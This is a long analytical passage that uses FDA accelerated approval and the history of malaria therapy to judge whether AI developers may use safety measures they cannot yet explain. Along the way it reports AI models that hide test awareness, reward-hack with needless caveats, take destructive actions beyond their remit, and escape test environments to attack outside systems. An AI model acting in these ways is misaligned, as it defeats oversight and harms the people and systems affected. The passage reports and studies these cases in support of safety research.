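Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a prominent case for explanation in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay. He considered it basically unacceptable for people to be ignorant of how powerful AI systems work. He hoped that by 2027 researchers would be able to examine a model's internals, much as a doctor examines a brain scan, and reliably detect most of its problems. But he did not propose to stop releasing models until then, and Anthropic has released many since.

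Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the strictest version of this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe AI systems as grown rather than built, because engineers understand the training procedure but not what it produces. They argue that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, and that the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. They want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, and they accept the sacrifices this would require.

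How close researchers are to supplying an explanation depends on what counts as one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up on completely reverse-engineering models. Researchers have had more success finding traces of particular states, such as a model recognizing that it is being tested. Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts until models did worse than chance at saying which ones came from tests. A probe, a simple program trained to read a model's internal activity, could still tell the test prompts from the others almost perfectly. The researchers could also change the models' behaviour by altering that activity, while random alterations had no such effect. However, they did this part of the work mainly on two small models, with about one billion and four billion weights.

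Anthropic uses similar methods on much larger models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal activity suggested the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, though it rarely wrote this down. Of the individual turns, 6.5% showed signs of awareness only in the internal activity, and 0.8% showed it in the text. Anthropic thought the rate was low enough that, together with its other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual cases.

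Another of Anthropic's tools translates a model's internal activity into sentences. The newsletter writer jeibros reports that it found signs that the model suspected a test but didn't write this down in 16% to 26% of safety-test transcripts, but in under 1% of transcripts from real users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also uses interpretability to help describe misconduct. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task, and its internal activity indicated that it was aware of overstepping at the time.

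These findings are useful, but they would not satisfy a rule requiring an explanation. They show that a model registers something, such as that it is being tested, but not how a particular training measure made the model less deceptive or whether the same change would occur in a larger model. Outsiders can seldom check the findings because, as Li and colleagues point out, these methods need access to a model's internals, which companies do not give for their most advanced systems.

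### The cost of waiting

The obvious objection is that people come to harm while researchers look for an explanation, as they did in the maternity wards where doctors dismissed Semmelweis. Supporters of the explanation-first view can concede much of this by drawing on Williamson's distinction between establishing that a treatment works and acting as though it does. People can use an established claim as evidence for further claims. But a doctor may reasonably give a treatment before anyone has established that it works, if it has little downside or if leaving the patient untreated would do serious harm.

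Applied to AI, this distinction gives the view its most defensible form. A developer could use an unexplained measure on a model as a precaution, so users would not have to go without its possible benefit. But until the measure was explained, the developer could not cite it as a reason to release a more dangerous model or to give an existing one more freedom.

Delay can still harm people, since a more capable model might help find a drug or repair insecure software, and a less careful company might release its own model in the meantime. The delay could also be very long. Psychiatrists still have no settled explanation of how lithium works, and a developer who had to explain every safety measure in full might never release anything. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome that for the most powerful systems, but most people who ask for explanations want less than that.

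A developer can also limit some kinds of harm without explaining the model. Li and Zhao propose a separate program that checks each action against the permissions the user has granted and blocks or narrows any action that exceeds them. A model with no permission to delete accounts cannot delete them, whatever it has learned. This works best when someone can list the permissions in advance, and Li and Zhao acknowledge that doing so for open-ended tasks is an unsolved problem.

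### Partial explanations

Another objection is that developers may need only part of an explanation. Aspirin, for example, helps patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery but can harm those whose stroke came from a burst one. A doctor with a brain scan can tell these patients apart without knowing everything aspirin does in the body. Howick and colleagues are generally sceptical of reasoning from mechanisms, but they accept this example and that of benoxaprofen, where one fact about the liver would have been enough to make doctors cautious.

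Partial knowledge has already helped in AI, since researchers exposed Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden misbehaviour without understanding most of the model.

Treating partial knowledge as reassurance is riskier. By 1982 researchers had established that DEHP, a chemical that makes plastics flexible, causes cancer in animals. In 2000 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) lowered its rating of the danger to people, because later studies had traced the rodents' liver tumours to a mechanism that seemed irrelevant to people. By 2011 researchers had found other mechanisms, some of them relevant to humans, and the agency raised the rating again. The evidence it used in 2000 had not shown how much was still unknown.

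The same applies to a developer who looks inside a model. If researchers find that a measure lowers the rate of deception only by making the model better at spotting tests, they have a strong reason to drop it. Finding no test recognition rules out that explanation, but the measure's good score may still have another bad explanation that nobody has thought to look for.

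## The case for provisional use with tracking and a way to stop

When the early evidence for a treatment is encouraging but thin, drug regulators sometimes let doctors use it for a narrow group of patients while its maker runs further trials, and take it off the market if the trials fail. An AI developer could treat an unexplained safety measure the same way. It would adopt the measure for a limited use, publish what is still unknown about it, track its effects, and decide beforehand which results would make it stop using the measure.

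A developer that uses a safety measure provisionally has a deadline for producing better evidence, unlike one that acts on results alone. Better outcomes can justify wider use even if nobody ever works out the mechanism. The developer has to set the stopping rule before it starts using the measure, because people who have built a product around a measure are poor judges of when to give it up.

### How regulators approve a drug provisionally

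In 1992, under pressure from the AIDS epidemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to grant accelerated approval. Malaria therapy came up as a precedent in the debate at the time. Congress tightened the procedure in 2022, after the FDA had approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug whose benefit the agency's own advisers doubted. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes the current version.

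The drug must treat a condition with severe, irreversible outcomes and few existing treatments. Its maker must show that it improves a surrogate endpoint, a substitute that researchers can measure sooner than the benefit patients want. For example, a cancer trial might measure whether tumours shrink instead of whether patients live longer. The FDA must consider the substitute "reasonably likely" to predict the benefit. The CAST trial of heart drugs showed that a correlation between the two is not enough.

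After approval the maker must run a confirmatory trial, which is supposed to measure the benefit itself. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to require that this trial be under way before approval. This helps enrollment, because patients are less willing to enter a trial, where they may get a placebo, once their doctor can prescribe the drug. The maker must also report its progress every 180 days, and the label must describe the uncertainty about the drug's benefit.

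Early trials are usually too small to reveal rare harms. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, found that the median trial behind 133 provisional cancer approvals had 130 patients. If none of 130 patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of adverse events (any harms that follow a treatment) after a drug goes on sale. American doctors and patients can send in reports, and companies must pass on serious, unexpected ones within 15 days. A report doesn't establish that the drug caused the harm. The reports also can't show how often a harm occurs, because nobody counts the patients who took the drug and stayed well.

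A register that follows everyone who receives a treatment supplies the missing count. Clozapine, an antipsychotic whose mechanism is still unsettled, occasionally destroys the white blood cells that fight infection, and several patients in Finland died of this in 1975. When the FDA approved the drug in 1989, it required regular blood counts, and doctors had to stop treatment if the count fell below a set level. The monitoring works well because doctors know which harm to look for, a cheap test finds it early, and the cells usually recover once the patient stops taking the drug. With an unexplained AI safety measure, developers may not know which harm to look for, have an easy way to find it early, or be able to reverse it by stopping.

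The FDA also publishes a register, *Project Confirm*, that sorts provisional cancer approvals into those still open, those with a verified benefit and those withdrawn. Its *Ongoing* list gives the required trial and original completion date for each open approval. The lymphoma drug Columvi, which the FDA approved in June 2023, had a trial due in September 2024 and was still on the list in 2026.

According to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, the FDA can quickly withdraw an approval if the maker fails to carry out the required study, the study shows no benefit, other evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or the maker promotes it with false or misleading claims. Companies can appeal. Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, stayed on the market for 30 months after the FDA proposed to withdraw it. Under the new powers, the FDA removed Pepaxto, a drug for multiple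 myeloma, in seven months.

### The record of accelerated approval

Between 1992 and 2022 the FDA provisionally approved 113 cancer drugs for 167 uses. Tibau and colleagues found that by August 2024 the FDA had converted 102 of these approvals (61%) to ordinary ones. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 31 (19%), and 34 (20%) were still provisional. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8 years.

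The FDA sometimes converts a drug's approval without a trial that confirmed the benefit. Mauro (2024) reports on a study of 46 cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted the approvals of 29, but only 20 of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, so it must have converted at least nine without that evidence. One reason is that some confirmatory trials measure another substitute instead of survival or quality of life.

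Confirmatory trials are also often late. In 2022 federal inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials were behind their original schedule. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, counted 24 overdue requirements in January 2026, seven by more than a year and one by almost five years. In an extreme case reported by BioWorld, the final trial report for the lymphoma drug Folotyn is due in 2030, more than two decades after the drug was approved. Some trials never produce an answer, and a lack of confirmatory data was the reason for nine of the 31 withdrawals that Tibau and colleagues studied.

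A late confirmatory trial is a bad sign, because the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their trials soonest, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of the 102 converted approvals. While trials are pending, patients take drugs that turn out to be no better than the alternatives. RAPS's *Study* describes three cancer drugs that the FDA approved provisionally but that later failed their confirmatory trials. Before the withdrawals, more than a quarter of patients with the relevant cancers received one of these drugs instead of standard care.

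According to an estimate cited by Kaltenboeck and colleagues, early access had also given 911,000 cancer patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each on average. They also report that enforcement has improved, with 25 cancer approvals withdrawn since 2021, compared with six from 1999 to 2021. Drugs were withdrawn sooner when the confirmatory trial was already under way at approval. Among the withdrawn drugs that Tibau and colleagues studied, the median time on the market was 3.8 years in those cases and 7.3 years otherwise.

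Tibau and colleagues also found that withdrawal may be less likely when a drug's mechanism is known. Doctors prescribe some cancer drugs only to patients whose tumours have a particular genetic change, because the drug acts on that change. The odds of withdrawal for these drugs were about a quarter of those for the others. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on 31 withdrawals, and the two groups of drugs may also differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that a regulator can reasonably ask for less evidence about outcomes when the mechanism is clear, and that an AI developer who doesn't know how a safety measure works should expect to need more.

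### The same steps for an AI safety measure

A developer who wanted to copy this procedure would start with a limited release. It might first add the measure to a model that only its own staff use, then extend it to a small share of customers, and later to everyone. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019, putting out larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse. A small release limits the damage from a common problem but can easily miss an uncommon one. If nobody finds a particular harm in 1,000 conversations, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 cases per million conversations. Even this estimate holds only if the first 1,000 conversations resemble the later ones.

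The equivalent of a confirmatory trial is the two-copy comparison described earlier, in which the comparison model is the copy trained without the measure. Developers are better placed than doctors to run such a trial, because no patient has to take the placebo and the comparison model never has to leave the company. The developer would need to compare the two models on something closer to real harm than the original safety test. For example, it could have both models do long software tasks in a sealed copy of the company's systems and count their unauthorised actions.

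*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to remove flawed tasks from reinforcement learning, mainly tasks open to reward hacking. As a rough comparison, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that models had exploited or could exploit, to see what might happen without this work. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It also gave advice on making bioweapons in order to satisfy a grader. The model behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

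This is good evidence that cheating in training can lead to dangerous behaviour elsewhere. It does not show how much the clean-up achieved, because the comparison model was trained on a high concentration of bad tasks. When Anthropic froze its training tasks for about a month in April to review them, it found problems in just over 10%. Without the clean-up, a model would have been trained on those tasks mixed in with many sound ones. A closer comparison would use that original mixture.

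Later models may respond differently to the same measure, so the developer would have to repeat the comparison for each new model. Training a very large model twice would be expensive, but developers apply many safety measures only during fine-tuning. For those measures, the developer can start both copies from the same partly trained model and repeat only the fine-tuning.

The developer would also keep a log of the measure's side effects and carry it over from one model to the next. The log would include lost abilities, refusals of harmless requests, signs that the model had become better at recognising tests, and anything odd that appeared after the measure was introduced, even if nobody was sure of the cause. In an example from Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview learned during training in February 2026 to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats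 to its answers. It also began to write notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the behaviour appeared.

The FDA's grounds for withdrawal apply almost unchanged to AI safety measures. A developer could promise to drop a measure if the developer missed the date for the comparison, if the comparison showed no benefit, if the log showed too much harm, or if the developer had misled people about the measure. The grounds concerning benefit and harm need numerical thresholds. For example, the invented measure from earlier cut deceptive answers from 80 to 5 in 1,000. The developer might keep it only if it at least halved deception in fresh conversations and lowered the score on a general test by no more than two percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting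 a fall from 80% to 78% on that test, the developer would need about 6,500 questions for each copy, or fewer if both copies answered the same ones. Chen and colleagues could not have applied such a rule, because their samples could confirm only losses of 11 to 13 points.

People can disregard even a clear threshold. Senior FDA staff thought that a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, should restore a missing protein to at least 10% of its normal level before anyone could expect a benefit. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51, which had restored less than 1%. Similarly, on a smaller scale, human reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. A company is more likely to follow a threshold if it is public and somebody outside the company can check it.

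### What developers have to report in 2026

Several governments now require developers to report serious AI incidents, but the rules concern failures of models, not the effects of safety measures.

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must track and report serious incidents, such as deaths or grave disruption to infrastructure. A voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a company that signs the code must report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in them, the corrective action and the root cause. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under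 the EU AI Act* adds that the European Commission wants companies to keep records continuously, because they can easily lose evidence of what led to an incident before they know it has happened.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office made its first formal requests to companies on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

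California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has a higher threshold. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars in damage
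- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A developer has 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reporting form must have fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the public will get an anonymised annual summary. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

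An incident in July 2026 showed how much reporting requirements depend on their definitions. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that European law did cover it but may not cover future incidents. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the European regulators.

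If an attack on another company can fall below the threshold, the side effects of a training measure almost always will. The honesty reward that taught Claude Mythos Preview to add too many caveats hurt nobody and almost certainly would not count as an incident under either law. People outside Anthropic could read about it six months later because the company chose to publish it. While a report of an adverse drug event names the drug, a report of an AI incident names the model, which may contain dozens of safety measures. A European report might identify one of those measures as the root cause, but only after something had gone badly wrong.

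SB 53's publication rules come closer to tracking safety measures. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess whether their safeguards against catastrophic risk work. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. A company can meet both requirements without reporting what any one training measure achieved or what drawbacks it had.

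California may soon require more. In November 2026 its government recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and use, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Independent testers with access to a model during training would be well placed to compare versions with and without a safety measure, if the state asked them to. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. They argue that governments could entrench ineffective policies by acting too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks by acting too late.

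### Late evidence

Drug companies miss their deadlines even though a regulator can take their product off the market. An AI developer that sets its own deadline is under less pressure. It also has a motive to delay, since it has little to gain from retesting a measure that already looks good.

Comparisons between models can be much faster than comparisons between groups of patients. A cancer trial has to wait to see whether patients survive, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents could train and score a small model in about half an hour. Comparisons on the largest models take far longer, but a delay of years will usually be the developer's choice. Such a delay would also matter more than it does for most drugs, because doctors may prescribe a drug for decades, while a developer may replace a model within a year. Evidence that took 3.1 years, the median for a cancer confirmation, would arrive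 long after people had stopped using the model.

Automatically removing a safety measure when its comparison is overdue could leave the public with a more deceptive model. Patients, by contrast, can return to standard treatment when the FDA withdraws a drug. A better penalty would leave the measure in place but borrow a limit from the explanation-first view, barring the developer from citing the measure to justify taking more risks. The developer would then have a reason to finish the comparison, and users would keep whatever protection the measure gives.

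### Stopping a measure that is part of the model

Quinine killed the malaria parasites and ended the fevers, though it could not undo the harm already done. Training leaves no separate thing to remove, because it changes the same weights that hold the model's other abilities, and later training changes them again. A developer can train against an unwanted side effect, but this may only hide it.

The more reliable method is to return to a checkpoint. Anthropic lost only three days of training because it noticed the problem quickly. If it had noticed three months later, it would have had to repeat three months of training or accept the side effect. To keep this option, a developer has to save a checkpoint just before introducing the measure and run the comparison before much else depends on the result.

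A developer that runs a released model on its own computers can return to an older version. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively. But customers may resist losing a model they like. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o that August, so many people protested that it soon restored access for paying users.

Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is a closer medical parallel than quinine because doctors cannot remove it from a patient. Its confirmatory trial missed its main goal, with treated children improving by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale and children on placebo by 1.9. The FDA nevertheless gave it full approval for children who could still walk. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded that the company stop shipping it, and parents campaigned to get it back. The FDA then allowed treatment to resume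 for children who could walk. Stopping the shipments could protect only new patients, not the nearly one thousand who had already been treated.

A developer can likewise leave a measure out of the next model even if it cannot remove it from the current one. Some of the measure's effects may persist, because developers often train new models partly on text that older models wrote, which can carry over some of the old models' habits. If a safeguard can work outside the weights, as a separate filter on the model's answers does, the developer can switch it off in minutes. If a measure only works in training, finding out whether it should stay is least disruptive before anyone has built on the model that contains it.

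## Did malaria therapy work?

Physicians who gave malaria to patients with general paresis published thousands of encouraging cases but never ran a fair trial comparing the therapy with no treatment. Some of the benefit they reported may have been real, but the surviving evidence cannot show how large it was. A historian has checked almost every patient at one Australian hospital against the records, and the benefit there looks much smaller than the psychiatrist in charge claimed.

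This makes it harder to cite malaria therapy as a case where doctors were right to act on results alone, because the results were weak and Wagner-Jauregg, at least, knew how to get better ones.

### The first patients in Vienna

Wagner-Jauregg's best-designed study, the alternation trial of 1900 and 1901, tested tuberculin rather than malaria. Treated patients had a higher remission rate, which made it reasonable to try fever again. But the trial is only indirect evidence for malaria, which causes fever in a different and more dangerous way.

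According to the James Lind Library, a former assistant recalled that Wagner-Jauregg had by then lost faith in reports that only listed treated cases and in comparisons with patients from earlier years. He had also come to distrust his own expectations, and left experimental treatments to his assistants so that he would influence the results less. Yet in 1917 he tried malaria on a handful of patients with no comparison group.

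Only nine of the ten patients caught malaria, which is probably why Wernstedt spoke of nine in his Nobel speech. Fiolet and Daey Ouwens (2020), in *Treatment Evaluation Takes Time*, report that two improved considerably and stayed well, four relapsed, two had to go to an asylum, and one died. Wernstedt counted three almost complete recoveries. Six of the nine improved at least briefly but only two stayed well, so the apparent success rate depended on how long the patients were followed.

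Luck alone is unlikely to explain why six of the nine patients improved. If each had a one-in-five chance of a complete or partial spontaneous remission, six or more would improve by luck only about three times in 1,000. But a doctor could also get six improvements by choosing promising patients or counting small changes as improvements. The four relapses resemble the ends of spontaneous remissions, most of which lasted only weeks or months.

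Wagner-Jauregg then inoculated four more patients, mistakenly using tropical malaria, and three of them died, bringing the total to four deaths among the first 14 patients. *Benefits and risks of psychiatric actions and the patientʼs right of self-determination* gives the same total but attributes all four deaths to the tropical parasite.

### Thousands of cases without a comparison group

By the end of 1921 the Vienna clinic had treated more than 200 patients, 50 of whom had returned to work, according to Wagner-Jauregg's assistant Josef Gerstmann. An international review in 1926 covered 2,460 published cases, in which 27.5% of the patients had improved greatly and another 25.6% moderately. The combined 53% is well above the 20% or so who might have improved without treatment.

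With 2,460 patients, chance could have moved the 27.5% by only about two percentage points either way. But nobody knows what would have happened to those same patients without malaria therapy. The 20% comes from other patients, in other hospitals, mostly in earlier years.

Published success rates also varied too widely for doctors to have been measuring the same thing. Wagner-Jauregg claimed full remission in 50% to 85% of patients, depending on how early he treated them. *Psychiatric effects of malaria and anti-malarial drugs*, a 2016 review, found that early reports described complete cures in up to a third of patients and partial cures in about half. One hospital might count patients as recovered once they went home, while another might wait until they returned to work.

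Fiolet and Daey Ouwens describe other weaknesses. Doctors often failed to explain how they had diagnosed patients or how ill those patients were. They used different strains of malaria and allowed different numbers of fevers. By 1924 some also gave malaria to people who had a positive blood test for syphilis but no symptoms, hoping to prevent general paresis. Doctors who counted these people could record successes in some who would never have become ill.

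It takes at least three years of follow-up to tell a treatment effect from a spontaneous remission, and most reports covered much less time. Before inducing the fevers, hospitals also tried to strengthen patients with fresh air, good food, massage and baths, which made it even harder to tell what had helped.

### Wagner-Jauregg's method of alternation

In 1926 Wagner-Jauregg published a comparison of two treatments, which he had assigned to patients alternately in order of admission. He gave 32 patients malaria alone and 33 malaria followed by Salvarsan, an arsenic compound. Since all 65 received malaria, the comparison could show only the effect of adding Salvarsan.

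Four years later a Danish psychiatrist claimed that injections of sulphur in olive oil would work better than malaria. Wagner-Jauregg called this speculation and said that only a direct comparison in similar patients could settle it. In 1931 he set out rules for such a comparison. A single researcher should choose all the patients on the same principles and assign them alternately to the two treatments. The same examiner should then judge everyone by the same standard, and check again after several years. He warned against comparing results from different places, because patients' prospects depended heavily on whether they were treated in an asylum, a clinic, a general ward or a private institution. He was surprised that nobody had copied his approach. Thinking it might need a name, he called it the *Simultanmethode*, or simultaneous method.

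Alternation is weaker than randomisation because the doctor knows which treatment the next patient will get, and can delay or refuse an admission accordingly. Even so, it was far better than the methods most of his colleagues used.

Wagner-Jauregg's tests never compared malaria with no treatment. By 1931 he thought that malaria worked and that leaving patients untreated would be irresponsible. He therefore tested new fever treatments against malaria, in groups of 10 or 11 patients, and malaria did better. These groups were too small to give strong evidence. None of the ten patients given Saprovitan went into remission, but ten untreated patients, each with a one-in-five chance of remission, would also produce no remissions about one time in nine.

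Wagner-Jauregg could have run a controlled trial of malaria therapy in the early 1920s, before it became the standard treatment. If malaria raised the share of patients who improved from 20% to 50%, a trial with about 40 patients in each group would have had an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. He had put 69 patients in each group when he tested tuberculin, and his clinic had treated more than 200 people with malaria by the end of 1921. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would have taken about 290 patients in each group, which several hospitals could have recruited together.

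Leaving some patients untreated would have been easier to defend then than in 1931. Malaria had killed several of the first patients, so nobody could be sure that patients who went without the therapy were worse off. Doctors could also have offered the therapy provisionally outside the trial, as regulators now allow with some cancer drugs.

Howick's defence of acting before the mechanism is understood depends on trials of this kind. Malaria therapy is a poor example of his policy's success, but it does not count against the policy, because physicians never followed that policy.

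### How many patients the treatment killed

Published death rates varied from 4% to 20%, partly because doctors treated patients at different stages of the disease and with different strains. Nicol, a British psychiatrist, gave a range of 10% to 15% in 1933 for those reasons. Doctors also disagreed about which deaths to blame on the treatment. *History of Human Challenge Studies* (Jamrozik and Selgelid, 2020) notes that in many cases nobody can now tell whether malaria or syphilis killed a patient who died after the fevers.

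Reported death rates varied widely at Ellery's clinic at Mont Park, in Australia. In mid-1927 the hospital used a malignant strain by mistake, and at least four, and perhaps six, of a handful of patients died. It restarted treatment that November with a milder strain. Ellery reported no deaths from treatment among his next 90 patients, although four of them died within about six weeks of inoculation. In the late 1930s a colleague reported a death rate of 12% at the hospital, and a later official report recorded seven deaths among 29 patients (24%).

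If the doctors who gave malaria had included an untreated group, they would not have needed to decide what had killed each patient. They could have counted every death in both groups and taken the difference between the totals as the harm, as the investigators did in CAST, the trial of heart drugs.

### Longer survival in a Dutch hospital

Some of the best modern evidence in favour of malaria therapy comes from the Vincent van Gogh psychiatric hospital in Venray, in the Netherlands. In *Neurosyphilis in the Netherlands*, Daey Ouwens (2019) identified 180 patients with general paresis who died there between 1924 and 1957, and found the clinical records of 105. Malaria therapy appeared in the records of 43 of them.

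A year after admission, 70% of the treated patients were still alive, compared with 48% of the other 62. After five years the figures were 28% and 8%. Median survival from admission was 1.8 years with malaria and 0.9 years without it. If both groups had the same prospects, chance would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time.

But doctors had chosen whom to treat. The treated patients were four years younger on average, and none was over 69, while the oldest untreated patient was 82. The groups otherwise looked alike, with half the patients in each ill for a year or less before admission and similar shares having already had some treatment for syphilis. Eight of the 43 treated patients had signs of syphilitic heart disease, so the hospital did not reserve malaria therapy for the healthiest patients. Daey Ouwens still thinks the treated patients may have been in better health,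 since records seldom include a doctor's reasons for choosing one patient over another.

A less obvious problem is that patients had to live long enough to receive the treatment, which at Venray began between two days and six months after admission. Patients who died before their planned treatment counted as untreated, so the treated group included nobody who had died while waiting. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

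The bias can be large. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients and plans to give half of them an ineffective treatment after two months. In each half, 10 patients die during those two months and another 15 die by the end of the year. The treated group is the 40 patients who survived the wait, and 25 of them (63%) are alive after a year. The untreated group is the other 50 patients plus the 10 who died waiting, and 25 of those 60 (42%) are alive. The bias alone produces a gap about as wide as the one at Venray.

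Early deaths were common at the real hospital too. *Prognostic factors regarding the treatment of dementia paralytica with malaria fever therapy*, an earlier conference abstract by Daey Ouwens, Fiolet and colleagues, reported that many patients died within two months of admission. But most of those who received malaria waited less time than in the example. Of the 42 with known dates, 30 began treatment within a month. Daey Ouwens also repeated the comparison without the patients who died within three weeks of admission, and the treated patients still lived longer. This removes part of the bias, but not the part caused by longer waits. A more thorough method would count every patient as untreated until the day of the injection.

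Immortal time bias cannot easily explain the five-year figures either. In the invented example, the treated group's survival rate stays at one and a half times the untreated group's, no matter how long the follow-up lasts. At Venray it was about one and a half times as high after one year and three and a half times as high after five. The treated patients may have lived longer because of the malaria, because of the arsenic and bismuth that followed it, or because they were healthier to begin with. The five-year figures are also based on very few survivors, about 12 in one group and 5 in the other.

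The way Daey Ouwens found her patients probably biased her results against malaria therapy. She used the hospital's register of deaths, so she could not include anyone who recovered, went home and died elsewhere. If malaria produced more such recoveries, her figures understate its benefit. For the same reason, her finding that 16% of treated patients died within two months of treatment may overstate the risk.

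### Ellery's patients at Mont Park

In 1929, Ellery wrote that "some of the blackest clouds have passed out of the psychiatric sky." At a medical congress that September, he reported that of the 90 patients he had treated at Mont Park since November 1927, 38 (42%) had gone home, 31 had improved and 21 had not. He compared this with a spontaneous remission rate of 4% from the literature.

Clayton had Ellery's list of these patients and found hospital records for 98% of them. She separated those who had come voluntarily from those doctors had certified as insane.

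| | Voluntary patients | Involuntary patients |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 29 | 59 |
| Diagnosed with general paresis | 41% | 84% |
| Discharged before July 1929 | 25 (86%) | 13 (22%) |
| Died before July 1929 | 2 (7%) | 14 (24%) |

Ellery published only the combined discharge rate for voluntary and involuntary patients. The voluntary patients raised it a great deal. By July 1929, more of the involuntary patients had died than gone home. Hospitals had hardly ever seen such voluntary patients before. Mont Park admitted one with a diagnosis related to syphilis from 1915 to 1926, and 32 in 1928. They paid for their stay and were probably better fed, in better health and more likely to have a family to go home to. The old remission rates came from people much more like the involuntary patients.

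Many of the voluntary patients did not have general paresis. Ellery believed that any syphilis of the nervous system would eventually become general paresis, so he treated every form with malaria. Some of the other forms progressed slowly or often ended in recovery. The diagnoses in the voluntary register include hypochondria, drug addiction and worry. Women, who tended to have milder forms, made up 16% of Ellery's involuntary patients, compared with 8% of those admitted to the state's asylums with general paresis a few years earlier.

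This wider diagnosis biased the comparison in favor of malaria therapy. Before malaria therapy, doctors often found general paresis hard to tell from milder forms, and if a patient responded to treatment, they tended to conclude that it had been a milder form. The old figures therefore left out these recoveries, while Ellery counted the same kind of recovery as a success for malaria.

He also relied on the state asylums' one-tube version of the Wassermann blood test, which was notorious for false positives. In 1929 it came back positive for 24% of new patients. Ellery, by then the department's pathologist, thought this was too high and switched to a four-tube version. In 1930 the share fell to 15.6%. If the patients in the two years were alike, about a third of the earlier positives were wrong. The error was probably smaller among his malaria patients, since most also had their spinal fluid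 tested. But at least one patient he discharged had a negative spinal fluid result, and some of the others may never have had syphilis of the brain.

Patients also received tryparsamide, an arsenic compound, every week after the fevers. John Stokes, an American specialist in syphilis, reported that tryparsamide alone brought complete remission in about a third of patients with general paresis and partial remission in another third. Ellery gave it without malaria to four patients, three of them in advanced stages, and all four went into remission. He also gave quinine alone to four patients, and all four improved somewhat.

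Ellery counted all four of his quinine cases as successes, which should have worried him. Doctors no longer use quinine to treat syphilis, and the most likely reason for his result is that he chose promising cases or was too quick to see improvement. If so, his judgement of the malaria patients is doubtful for the same reason.

His figures left out some of the sickest patients. Clayton found nine who died in 1928 without receiving malaria, five at Mont Park and four at another institution. Doctors probably had good reason not to treat them, but the older remission rates included patients like these, so leaving them out made malaria look better by comparison.

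Ellery's classification was unreliable too. One patient on his list of discharges had died after Ellery injected him with morphine by mistake, and another never left the hospital and died there in 1940. A third went home, but his wife described him as almost blind, mute and barely able to leave his chair. Another had improved considerably before he received malaria.

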